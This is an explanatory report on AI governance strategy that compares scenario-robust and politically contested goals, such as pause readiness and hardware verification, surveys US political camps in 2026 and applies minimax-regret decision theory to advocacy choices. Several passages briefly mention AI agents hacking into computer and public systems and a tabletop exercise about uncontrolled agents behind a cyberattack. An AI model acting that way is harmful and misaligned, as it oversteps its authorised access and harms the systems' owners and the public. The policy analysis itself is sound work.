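# AI governance goals that hold up across scenarios but lack support from major political camps

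## Scenarios, political camps and limited influence

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, institutions and international agreements through which governments and companies steer AI development. Advocacy groups do much of the work of getting these rules adopted. They draft bills, brief officials, look for allies and pay for campaigns. A small group can push hard for only one measure at a time.

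A group in Washington might have to choose between two AI bills for 2027. The first would require AI developers to report serious incidents to a federal office, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system outside the company. Few people oppose it. The second would create the legal and technical capacity to halt the training of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of the day. This would require an official with authority to order a halt, a register of the data centres where training happens, and a way to check that the machines have stopped. That capacity could matter a great deal if AI development goes badly, but the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and part of the industry would fight the bill. Which bill the group should use its limited influence on depends on what makes a goal useful and what makes it accepted, which are different things.

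### Two kinds of robustness

A scenario is one plausible course for AI development, including how fast it moves, how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend (the alignment problem), and how well the major states get along. A goal is scenario-robust if it does acceptably well in most plausible scenarios, not only in the most likely one. Analysts test for this with scenario planning, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines as a group of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures.

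A goal can also be robust to disagreement between political camps. A political camp is an organised constituency (a party faction, an industry, a movement, a government) that can advance, stall or block a measure. A goal is contested if at least one major camp actively opposes it, and a consensus goal if none does.

*AI Preparedness*, a study by the Brussels think tank CFG, rated more than forty policy options for Europe separately on political tractability and on how well they hold up across five futures. The futures range from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. A unified EU capital market held up in all five. CFG considered it critical if a few firms dominate AI or if the United States and China race, and still valuable, though less urgent, if progress plateaus. It received only one star out of three for tractability because member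 states would have to harmonise entrenched national financial rules. CFG favoured tractable options when it cut the list to twenty, so the final portfolio tends to leave out the goals that a powerful camp would fight hardest.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine "strategic visions", or high-level views of how to get safely through the transition to powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looked desirable in almost all of them. A wider American lead over China looked less valuable in the visions whose goal is to preserve an international balance of power.

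| | No major camp opposes it | At least one major camp opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Does acceptably well in most scenarios** | Better cybersecurity at AI developers | Capacity to pause frontier AI development |
| **Does well only in some scenarios** | Job retraining planned for slow automation | A wider US lead over China |

The retraining entry is a hypothetical example. Few people would object to a programme that moves displaced workers into new jobs over ten years, but it depends on automation taking ten years.

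The political test is also stricter than the scenario test. A goal can fail in a few scenarios and still count as robust, but opposition from a single camp makes it contested. With about ten camps, almost any measure that leaves somebody with less money or power will be contested, so the label matters less than who opposes the measure and what they can block.

Political camps may oppose a scenario-robust goal for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each of three movements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects misaligned superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments step in. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance unless regulators get in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts harm to marginalised communities first. The paper concludes that each narrative presents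 AI's course as more or less fixed, which narrows the policies its followers will consider. One text per movement is thin evidence, and on the paper's own reading the third text leaves plenty of room to refuse a technology. But if the conclusion is right and each camp plans only for its own scenario, a goal that does acceptably well in all those scenarios should satisfy every camp. If a camp still opposes a goal that does acceptably well in its own scenario, a better forecast will probably not change its mind. Its objection is about who bears the burden, who gains control, or whether it trusts the people who would hold the power.

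### Four contested goals

Pause readiness is a government's technical, legal and institutional capacity to slow or halt frontier AI development, built before any decision to use it. In 2026, 1,171 AI-company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support such tools. Opponents see these tools as the first step towards an actual halt.

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care, which would shield it under a negligence rule. Developers and their investors object that no amount of care would protect them from strict liability.

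Hardware-enabled verification uses functions in or around AI chips to let an outside party check where the chips are or how their owners use them. Chipmakers worry that foreign customers will avoid chips that American officials can check on.

Under international inspection, foreign or international inspectors check that a state and its companies are keeping to agreed limits on AI. Rival governments would have to open some of their most sensitive facilities to one another.

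### The camps in late 2026

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six factions. Chipmakers, China hawks and foreign governments add to this list, and several of the camps are divided internally over these governance goals.

The White House's priority is winning. Its web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance. Officials disagree, however, about how much oversight AI companies need. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including a voluntary government review of top models. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon are wary of a slowdown and of rules that would leave the leading companies with less competition. So far, the result is self-regulation. Trump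 and the heads of leading AI companies agreed in September on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December, six companies set deadlines of the end of 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This camp therefore tolerates a fair amount of oversight as long as Congress does not write it into law.

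Pro-innovation Republicans in Congress share the fear of smothering American companies. Their donor allies, whom Gage calls the Tech Right, want preemption, meaning one federal law that displaces state laws on AI. Populist Republicans worry instead about lost jobs, the power of a small technology elite, and the effects on children and local communities, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Their proposals are firmest on chatbots for minors and on data centres, and vague on labour, where the obvious remedies fit poorly with Republican economics. Concern has also spread beyond the populists. After Trump dismissed AI's dangers as a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they take those dangers seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

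China hawks in both parties care most about keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for corporate clients, predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press the Commerce Department on its approval of chip sales to China and on resale to barred users. Of the four goals, chips that reveal their location directly serve this camp's purpose, but an inspection treaty requires a bargain with Beijing.

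Progressive Democrats distrust AI companies as much as the technology. They want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but the rest of the party has not backed them. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), the party is split between members who want to compromise with Republicans and members who want sweeping regulation.

The AI laboratories moved further than any other camp during 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower race, as Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Sacks replies that if the labs think the frontier is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down. The signatories of the statement *Pacing the Frontier* had already said that competition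 stops any one company or country from slowing alone. The companies are also divided. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the statement, while its chief AI scientist signed it (Huxiu, *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but according to Gage, its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main network of political committees against AI regulation.

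Chipmakers want to sell as many chips as they can, including to China. Nvidia, the largest, signed the September accord but has publicly rejected kill switches and back doors in its products.

Safety groups think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on frontier developers soon. They disagree about how far to go and whose money to accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for a halt or strict international control. The Public First network, which backs candidates in both parties, is funded largely by $40 million from Anthropic.

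Americans mainly invoke China's government in the AI debate as a reason to hurry. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) covered a September post in which Trump wrote that President Xi had announced China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but a rival's paraphrase is weak evidence of Chinese policy. Beijing more clearly wants to get advanced chips and stay out of a control regime that Washington designs. The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and runs an institute that tests frontier models, but it also wants the growth that AI companies promise. The EU worries about falling behind and depending on foreign suppliers, and it is divided between defenders of its digital rules and those who want them lighter. CFG advises the EU to build verification technology and offer to broker between the larger powers, which would make Europe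 a likely supporter of two of the four goals.

### Three meanings of "lacks support"

Saying that a goal lacks support may mean that a camp with the power to block it opposes it. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators and 256 Democratic representatives after the November elections, with a few seats missing from the count. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so five Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On those figures, a bill that Trump vetoes needs 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, even if no Democrat defects. The dozen or so Republicans who spoke to MS NOW are far fewer than that, and worrying about AI does not commit them to a particular bill. Basu judged in September that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable,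 probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

Governments also fail to legislate when they are indifferent. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* traces how far official attention fell between the British summit of 2023 and its successor in Paris in early 2025, where the US vice president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The paper recommends arguing harder for the importance of the risks, finding proposals that genuinely serve another priority as well, and preparing for interest to return. These are good remedies for inattention, but they do much less to overcome opposition from a chipmaker that has read the bill closely and dislikes it.

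A goal may also have voters' support without their leaders' support. Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, argued that large majorities in both parties wanted tougher AI rules while Democratic leaders held back. The piece is commentary and predates the elections, but the gap shows up elsewhere. One source said in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that Humans First, a group that claims to represent Trump's base, has no access to the White House. Reluctant leaders matter less where voters can decide for themselves. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. However, this route is narrow, because a state ballot measure might change liability law but no ballot measure can conclude an inspection treaty.

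### Political capital and how scarce it is

Political capital is the credibility, access, staff time, money and favours that advocates can use to influence a decision. Choosing between the two bills is hard only if these resources are limited, and some are much more limited than others.

Money was fairly abundant in 2026. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs (campaign committees that may raise and spend without limit) at $72.3 million. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it picked and finished with more than $20 million unspent. Two committees of what she calls AI Populists defeated all 11 candidates they targeted. Most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and she warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. One of the two committees, Guardrails Alliance,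 wants to make AI money a political liability. If it succeeds, a donation from an AI company could lose a candidate more votes than it gains.

Staff hours and legislative time are scarce. Staff who spend an hour on one bill cannot spend it on another, and a Congress with a full agenda may vote on only one AI bill in a session, or none.

Credibility is harder to classify, because using it can increase it. Solender found that within a week of current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly warning about existential risk in September, several new cross-party efforts appeared and older bills gained momentum. The warnings seem to have increased the employees' influence, but AI agents had also been hacking into public systems, which separately frightened lawmakers, and the House leadership still signalled that it would leave for recess without acting. Using credibility can also reduce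 it. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The damage to credibility from a bold position depends partly on who takes it, since an independent group could make the same demand and face less suspicion.

Influence with one camp also does not transfer easily to another. Public First backed candidates in both parties, but its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. The network therefore has new allies in the Democratic majority but few among Republicans, whose president can veto legislation.

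The amount of influence needed to pass a measure also depends on timing. Solender observes that cross-party lawmaking in Congress now tends to follow crises. Whittlestone recommends drafting blueprints for measures that cannot pass today, so that they are ready for a policy window, the short period, often after a shock, when blocked measures can pass. Drafting takes staff time but few political favours, since no legislator has to take a public position. The Washington group could write the pause bill and lobby for incident reporting in the same year, but it would face a hard choice over which to raise in a half-hour meeting with a senator.

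## Decision theory on contested and agreed goals

If the group knew how AI development would go, it could rank the two bills by how much each would help and more easily settle what to raise with the senator. Forecasts are not good enough for that. Convergence Analysis's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* reports that one analysis of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress found that the crowd's predictions only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed about AI after months of debate.

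Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out a method for choices like this, called robust decision making, in the RAND Corporation book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely each outcome is, or how good or bad it would be. In AI policy, all three are unknown or disputed.

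### Choosing the option that fails least badly

An analyst using robust decision making first lists the available policies, the uncertainties outside the decision maker's control, each party's measures of success, and the relationships among them. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. The analyst looks for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most scenarios, then finds the ones in which it does worst and tries to redesign it.

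The yardstick is regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future:

*Regret of policy j in future f = performance of the best policy in f − performance of j in f*

A policy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and measures of success.

The statistician Leonard Savage had built a simpler rule on the same idea in 1951. Under minimax regret, the decision maker finds the largest regret that each option could produce and takes the option for which that figure is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, illustrates it with three actions whose payoffs depend on which of three states the world is in:

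| | Payoff in states 1, 2 and 3 | Regret in states 1, 2 and 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | $10, $10, $2 | 0, 20, 5 | 20 |
| Action 2 | $1, $30, $1 | 9, 0, 6 | 9 |
| Action 3 | $4, $18, $7 | 6, 12, 0 | 12 |

Action 1 pays $10 in state 2, where action 2 would have paid $30, so its regret is $20. Action 2 has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice under the regret rule, even though it pays only $1 in two of the three states. Max-min, a more cautious rule that compares only the worst payoffs, favors action 3, which never pays less than $4. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes max-min as often too conservative.

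The choice between max-min and minimax regret matters for AI. Suppose that in one scenario nobody can control advanced AI and no available policy would help. That scenario could dominate a max-min analysis because it contains the worst outcomes, but it wouldn't affect the choice of policy under minimax regret because every policy does equally badly in it.

Minimax regret also has weaknesses, and Lempert and colleagues do not follow it strictly. They tested their method on how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the 21st century. One candidate policy, No Increase, held emissions per unit of GDP constant after 2010 whatever the cost. Another, Safety Valve, had the same target but relaxed it if the annual cost passed 1 percent of GDP. No Increase had the smallest maximum regret of the strategies in their final comparison, but they judged Safety Valve more robust because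 its regret was lower in most futures.

They then worked out what somebody would have to believe to reject Safety Valve. Its regret was high in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. A decision maker should switch to the best alternative only if each of those 51 futures seemed nearly ten times as likely as any of the others. This method is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because people who disagree about the exact odds may still agree on which side of the threshold they fall.

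Savage himself listed several problems with minimax regret, and Lempert and colleagues repeat them. The rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. In a group, an opinion carries the same weight however many people hold it, so one participant can swing the result. In the AI debate, a camp such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's or Marc Andreessen's could do this by adding a scenario in which its rival's policy ends in ruin.

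### Policies that somebody has to adopt

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes applying robust decision making to AI, using thousands of generated scenarios instead of a few likely ones. The standard form of the method has a large gap for advocates, however, because it compares policies as if the person choosing could put any of them into force.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they had no particular decision makers in mind to carry out their recommendations, and imagined handing the analysis to gatherings such as United Nations environmental summits. They also left out how one region's policy might change another region's choices. This simplification was sensible for demonstrating a method, but it leaves out most of what an advocacy group has to worry about.

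Robustness is a poor guide to whether a policy will be adopted, as a recent climate study shows. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derived candidate policies from 100 model structures in the literature and ranked them by their maximum regret across all 100. Robustness called for faster emissions cuts. But those are the cuts fossil-fuel producers would fight hardest, and a low regret score does not win them over.

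Under minimax regret, an option that nobody can adopt can even distort the choice among feasible ones. Suppose a fourth action is added to Bonanno's table, paying $25 in state 1 and nothing in the other two. Its maximum regret is 30, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best payoff in state 1, which increases action 2's largest regret to 24, so the choice moves from action 2 to action 1, whose largest regret is still 20. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* lists this among the standard objections to minimax regret, as a failure of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". An advocacy group that added an ideal but hopeless treaty to its list could therefore change its choice among the bills it might get passed.

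An analyst could close this gap within the method by treating adoption as one more uncertainty. RAND researchers have moved in this direction. *An evolutionary model of industry transformation* (Isley and three colleagues, 2013) uses a model that includes a lobbying game to study whether emission controls can last politically. *The Effect of Near-Term Policy Choices on Long-Term Greenhouse Gas Transformation Pathways* (2015) uses a game-theoretic model to compare how near-term policy choices shape later emissions, because some reforms change society permanently and others fade.

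Lempert and colleagues also hoped their method would create agreement by showing parties with different expectations that one policy suits them all. This would not persuade a chipmaker that expects to lose customers under the policy in every scenario.

### The gain from one unit of political capital

An advocacy group does not choose between a world with a pause law and a world with an incident-reporting law. It chooses where to spend the next unit of political capital, which might be a month of a lobbyist's time or a favour from a committee chair. The gain from that unit is:

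*Gain = Σ (probability of the scenario × rise in the chance of adoption × value if adopted) − damage to other goals*

The sum runs over all the scenarios. The rise in the chance of adoption is the difference that the effort makes, which is easy to confuse with the chance itself. If a bill has a 95 percent chance of passing without the group's help, the group can add at most 5 percentage points, the same gain as raising another bill's chance from 1 percent to 6 percent. If a bill has no chance of passing even with the group's help, the effort adds nothing, so the fact that few people are working on a goal is not enough to recommend it.

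The Washington group's two bills are an example, with incident reporting as the consensus goal and pause readiness as the contested one. The numbers here are illustrative, with values in arbitrary units. The probability is 0.5 that AI development is gradual, 0.3 that it is fast with a warning incident, and 0.2 that it is fast without one. If Congress adopts incident reporting, it is worth 10 in the gradual scenario, 8 in the fast scenario with a warning, and 4 in the fast scenario without one. Pause readiness is worth 15, 60 and 40 in the same scenarios.

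If adoption were free, there would be nothing to discuss. Pause readiness is worth more in every scenario, so it has no regret anywhere.

Suppose, though, that one unit of effort raises the chance of incident reporting by 10 percentage points but the chance of pause readiness by only 2. Incident reporting has an average value of 8.2 across the scenarios, so the effort adds 0.82 in expected value. Pause readiness has an average value of 33.5, so the same effort adds 0.67. Incident reporting gains more per unit of effort, even though its average value is only about a quarter that of pause readiness.

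Now suppose part of the effort goes into preparation, such as drafting the bill and finding sponsors, so that it adds 5 points in the warning scenario. The gain from working on pause readiness rises to 1.21. But if the push also irritates enough legislators to set incident reporting back 5 points, the gain falls to 0.80, and incident reporting is narrowly ahead again. The two goals break even when that setback is about 4.8 points.

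| One unit of effort | Gradual | Fast, with warning | Fast, no warning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, +10 points | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Pause readiness, +2 points | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Pause readiness, +5 points after a warning | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.21 |
| The same, with 5 points of damage | −0.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

The middle columns show the gain within each scenario, before weighting by its probability.

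A small error in estimating how much effort helps pause readiness could reverse the ranking. Without the extra preparation, pause readiness needs a rise of about 2.4 points to match incident reporting, so it ranks below incident reporting at 2 points and well above it at 3. No lobbyist can tell whether effort will move a bill by 2 points or 3, so two sensible people could agree about every scenario and still disagree about where to spend the month. A one-point error matters less for incident reporting, where it changes the gain by only 0.08, compared with 0.34 for pause readiness.

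Once the table includes adoption, the option that minimax regret favours depends on preparation. Without preparation, incident reporting falls short of the best option by at most 0.4 in any scenario and pause readiness by at most 0.7, so minimax regret favours incident reporting. It favoured pause readiness before the table included adoption. With preparation, the largest regrets are 2.2 for incident reporting and 0.7 for pause readiness, so it favours pause readiness again. This holds even with 5 points of damage, although the average gain then narrowly favours incident reporting. In that case, the group's choice depends on whether it cares more about the average gain or about missing its best opportunity.

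The threshold approach of Lempert and colleagues can also show how likely the warning scenario has to be before pause readiness is the better use of effort. If the other two scenarios stay in their ratio of five to two, the threshold is about 49 percent without extra preparation, 15 percent with it, and 31 percent with preparation and 5 points of damage. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff with a clear warning at 25 percent should therefore want to know how much damage the push would do before arguing further about timelines.

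### When the chance of adoption depends on the scenario

The extra 3 points of preparation mattered so much because they fell in the scenario where pause readiness is worth most. An analyst who multiplied the average rise of 2.9 points by the average value of 33.5 would get about 0.97 instead of the correct 1.21. The 0.24 difference arises because the measure is easiest to pass when it is most useful.

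There is some reason to expect that pattern. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) start from the view that US policy on artificial general intelligence is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed in advance. They ran a two-hour exercise four times, in which participants played the president's senior national security officials. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Many thought the government lacked the means to respond. They wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis, including a way to find compromised systems and shut them down.

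That supports preparation, but it is weaker support for pause readiness. The participants were role-playing, and they wanted tools to stop rogue agents that were already loose, which is different from legal authority to stop the training of new models. They also preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If officials wrongly blamed China for an AI accident, they might speed up American development, and the accident would then make a pause law less likely.

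A warning could also be so persuasive that advocates become unnecessary. If Congress would write and pass a pause law after a disaster even without the group's draft, the group's effort doesn't raise the law's chance of passing in that scenario, and the gain from working on pause readiness drops to 0.31. The case for preparation therefore depends on a warning that makes a law possible but not certain, or on an opportunity too brief for anyone without a draft to use. A ready draft could also lead to a better law than one written in a week, which would make passage more valuable rather than more likely.

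The September 2026 warnings from AI company employees seem to have created only a limited opportunity for policy change, since they got a reaction from Congress but House leaders still planned to leave for recess.

In the fast scenario without a warning, there is no window, so the group has to have passed the law already, while the world looked much as it does in the gradual scenario. Advocates most worried about this scenario have a reason to push now, when opposition is strongest, and preparing for a crisis does not help them.

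### The value of being able to decide later

Pause readiness is an option in the financial sense, because it lets a government halt AI development without obliging it to. It is valuable because the government can choose to use it only in scenarios where it helps.

In a second illustrative example, a halt itself does 40 units of harm in the gradual scenario, by needlessly delaying useful technology. It is worth 60 units in the fast scenario with a warning and 40 in the fast scenario without one. With the same probabilities as before, committing to a halt today is worth 6 units. Being able to decide later is worth 26, before subtracting the cost of maintaining the capacity to halt, because the government would not halt development in the gradual scenario.

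The option is worth 26 only if officials can tell which scenario they are in. If they fail to recognise the fast scenario that comes without a warning, which seems likely, it is worth 18. If they also mistakenly order a halt in one gradual scenario out of five, it is worth 14. Registers of data centres and ways to check what the centres are doing would help officials tell the scenarios apart, so these parts of pause readiness may be worth more than the legal power to order a halt.

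The idea that governments should keep their options open has wide support in the literature. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers facing deep uncertainty need the capacity and resources to act early and scale up their response. Lempert and colleagues find that robust strategies are often adaptive, changing as information arrives. But they also warn that decision makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. Creating a pause office without the power to order a pause would be an example.

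Option value can also support strategies that don't involve a pause. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to maximise decision makers' long-term options. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences against adversaries' AI-enabled forces, and they explicitly say that their strategy does not involve restricting the pace of AI progress. A group that wanted to preserve options without opposing the White House could start with this strategy.

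Opponents of pause readiness understand the option well but object that governments tend to use the powers they have. Lempert and colleagues suggest a partial answer. In their example, an environmental assessment before a construction project wins the most support when both sides believe its result will decide whether the project goes ahead. A pause law might likewise lose some opponents if it tied a halt to a published test result and made the halt expire unless Congress renewed it. Both provisions would make the power harder to abuse, but also harder to use quickly.

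### Goals that do harm in some scenarios

In the worked example, pause readiness had positive value in every scenario. Its opponents would assign it a negative value in the gradual scenario. They might expect the capacity to pause to deter investment, or officials to misuse it. A pause could also do harm when it ends, if chips kept improving during it and developers then trained much larger models all at once.

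The same formula applies here. If pause readiness is worth −15 in the gradual scenario instead of 15, the gain with preparation falls from 1.21 to 0.91, which is still more than the gain from incident reporting as long as the push does no damage to other goals. The two would be equal if the harm in the gradual scenario reached 24. That much harm seems possible if officials used the law carelessly, so the estimates for the gradual scenario deserve as much attention as those for the frightening ones.

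The harm also occurs in the most likely scenario, which has a probability of one half, so an advocate who supports the pause bill has an even chance of looking wrong even if the decision was correct. Looking wrong would make the advocate less credible in later rounds, so some of the damage to other goals could come years after the vote.

Safety Valve shows that even a carefully built robust policy can fail badly. In its worst simulated future, cheap and gentle pollution limits let the environment decline until epidemics killed much of the population in the poorer half of the world. Lempert and colleagues thought this future rather perverse and said participants might reject it, but noted that perverse scenarios do sometimes happen.

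### Dividing the effort

So far the group has had one unit to spend. With more units, returns usually diminish. The first meeting with a committee's staff may decide whether they read the bill at all, while the tenth adds little. If a second unit adds only 6 points to incident reporting, it gains 0.49, less than the 0.67 it would gain if spent on pause readiness, even without preparation. The group should switch to pause readiness once the next unit would add fewer than about 8 points to incident reporting, the easier bill.

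Effort on a contested goal may achieve nothing until there is enough of it. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, for example, raising a bill's support from 45 senators to 50 does not get it passed. Suppose the first five units of effort add nothing and the sixth adds 20 points. A group with only three units should contribute none unless it knows that others will supply the rest.

That is one reason to think about the movement as a whole. If two groups with one unit each both work on incident reporting, they gain at most 1.64, and less if returns diminish. If one group instead works on pause readiness with preparation, and its push lowers incident reporting by 5 points, the pair gains 1.62. The split is better if the second unit on incident reporting would add fewer than about 9.8 points.

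Using separate organisations may also reduce the damage. Legislators who dislike the pause bill can blame the group that brought it and keep meeting the group that only wants incident reports. If the separation cuts the damage from 5 points to 1, the pair gains 1.95. The experiments on bold demands could test whether legislators make this distinction, since they might well treat two groups with the same donors as a single lobby.

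These sums assume that the value of having both laws equals their separate values added together. Having both could be worth more, because incident reports would help officials decide when to use their power to pause. It could be worth less if Congress passed incident reporting, decided that it had dealt with AI, and moved on.

Even a single group can split its effort, since it can draft a pause bill without using up its meeting with the senator. If drafting alone added 3 points in the warning scenario and offended nobody, it would gain 0.54, and the group could still use the meeting to gain 0.82 on incident reporting. Doing both looks better than putting everything into either bill, provided the group has staff hours to spare and a quietly drafted bill is enough to make a difference in a crisis, which it may not be without a sponsor.

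### Does robustness justify the cost of opposition?

Under the formula, a goal that helps however AI turns out may still not be worth fighting for. Suppose a contested goal is worth 12 in every scenario, which makes it robust and better than incident reporting in all three. If effort raises its chance of success by 2 percentage points, the gain is 0.24, less than a third of what the same effort would gain on incident reporting. The contested goal would have to be worth 41 in every scenario to match that gain.

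Robustness also doesn't distinguish contested goals from consensus goals, because many consensus goals are robust too. Incident reporting and better cybersecurity at AI developers, for example, do some good in all three scenarios. Expert ratings can show which goals are useful in many futures, but they don't measure how much a month of lobbying would change the vote.

Advocates who back a robust goal are less likely to do harm if they have misjudged the future, and people with very different forecasts can campaign for it together. Campaigning together could make their efforts more effective, though mainly by recruiting people who had no strong view.

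The better argument for a contested goal is that it would be worth several times as much as the alternatives in some fairly likely scenario, and that advocates can improve its chances there. The figure of 1.21 for pause readiness rests on this argument, and about three-quarters of the figure comes from the warning scenario. A group that commits its capital on this basis is betting on one kind of future, even if the law it wants would be useful in every scenario.

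## Expert surveys and scenario exercises on which goals hold up

The worked example used invented values for pause readiness, and a group making a real decision would want better ones. Nobody can measure these values, because no government has yet experienced a fast takeoff. The best available substitute is the judgement of people who study AI policy. Some researchers have asked specialists to rate long lists of goals. Others have scored policies against imagined futures, or described one future in detail to find where a policy stops working.

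### A survey from just before ChatGPT

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises large funders, sent out its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in October and November 2022. The survey went to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, the part of the field most concerned with AI's effect on humanity's long-term future, and 107 replied.

The team asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but broader than a single project. The team's example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents also described their "theory of victory", the main way they thought humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe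 from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

Asking for forecasts alongside ratings lets researchers test for robustness. If people who expect transformative AI in five years and people who expect it in thirty both want a goal funded, its appeal probably doesn't depend on timelines. But splitting 107 people by forecast leaves small subgroups, and since the team selected them for their knowledge of one school of thought, they may agree for reasons unrelated to timelines.

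The question about funding also combines a goal's value with its political feasibility, which the gain formula keeps separate. Respondents would oppose funding work on a pause if they thought it would be valuable but politically hopeless, or if they thought it would do harm. The combined judgement may be enough for a funder, but an advocate deciding whether to try to change the politics needs to know which objection respondents had.

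Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results with people who request access and agree to follow its policy on passing the information on. The ratings of individual goals, and how much respondents disagreed about them, are therefore not public. This limits their use in politics, since an advocate can't persuade a senator with figures that the senator's staff can't look up.

The survey is also old. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later noted that it predated ChatGPT and the policy windows that opened afterwards, and guessed that readers would find odd omissions in it. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slower race, so anyone who rated a goal lower in 2022 because no powerful group would support it would need to reconsider. Opinions about what a pause would achieve are probably less outdated than opinions about whether money could make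 one more likely.

### Testing goals against nine visions

Delaney and colleagues compared goals across nine strategic visions for handling advanced AI, each meant to address three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI systems, a war caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group of people. They rated each vision on the three dangers and on feasibility, and they call the ratings subjective. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit of an AI governance course, explains how the visions fit on two axes, one from private to government control and the other from centralised to distributed development.

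Better cybersecurity at AI developers does well almost everywhere on that map because model theft can undermine very different strategies. A government racing to build advanced AI before its rivals loses its lead if one of them steals the model. Governments that have agreed on limits lose some of the benefit if a stolen copy reaches someone outside the agreement. A company that wants to spend six months on safety tests may feel unable to wait if a thief could release the same system next week.

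A larger American lead over China is more divisive. It could give a careful American project time to make its systems safe, but it would alarm any government that feels secure only while no country is far ahead. Two people with the same forecast of AI progress could still disagree about this goal because one wants an American victory and the other wants a stable balance. Delaney and colleagues trace other disagreements to "cruxes", open factual questions such as how fast AI will advance and how much it will change relations between states.

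Counting the visions in which a goal looks good treats all visions as equally important. But a goal that helps slightly in eight visions might be worth less than one that decides whether the only feasible vision succeeds. The count is more useful for finding goals that would do harm in some visions, as a larger American lead might, than for ranking goals that are compatible with all of them.

### Scoring policies for Europe

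CFG generated its futures more mechanically. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape AI's course, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question. Two examples are whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The researchers discarded any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten typical futures, and asked outside experts for criticism.

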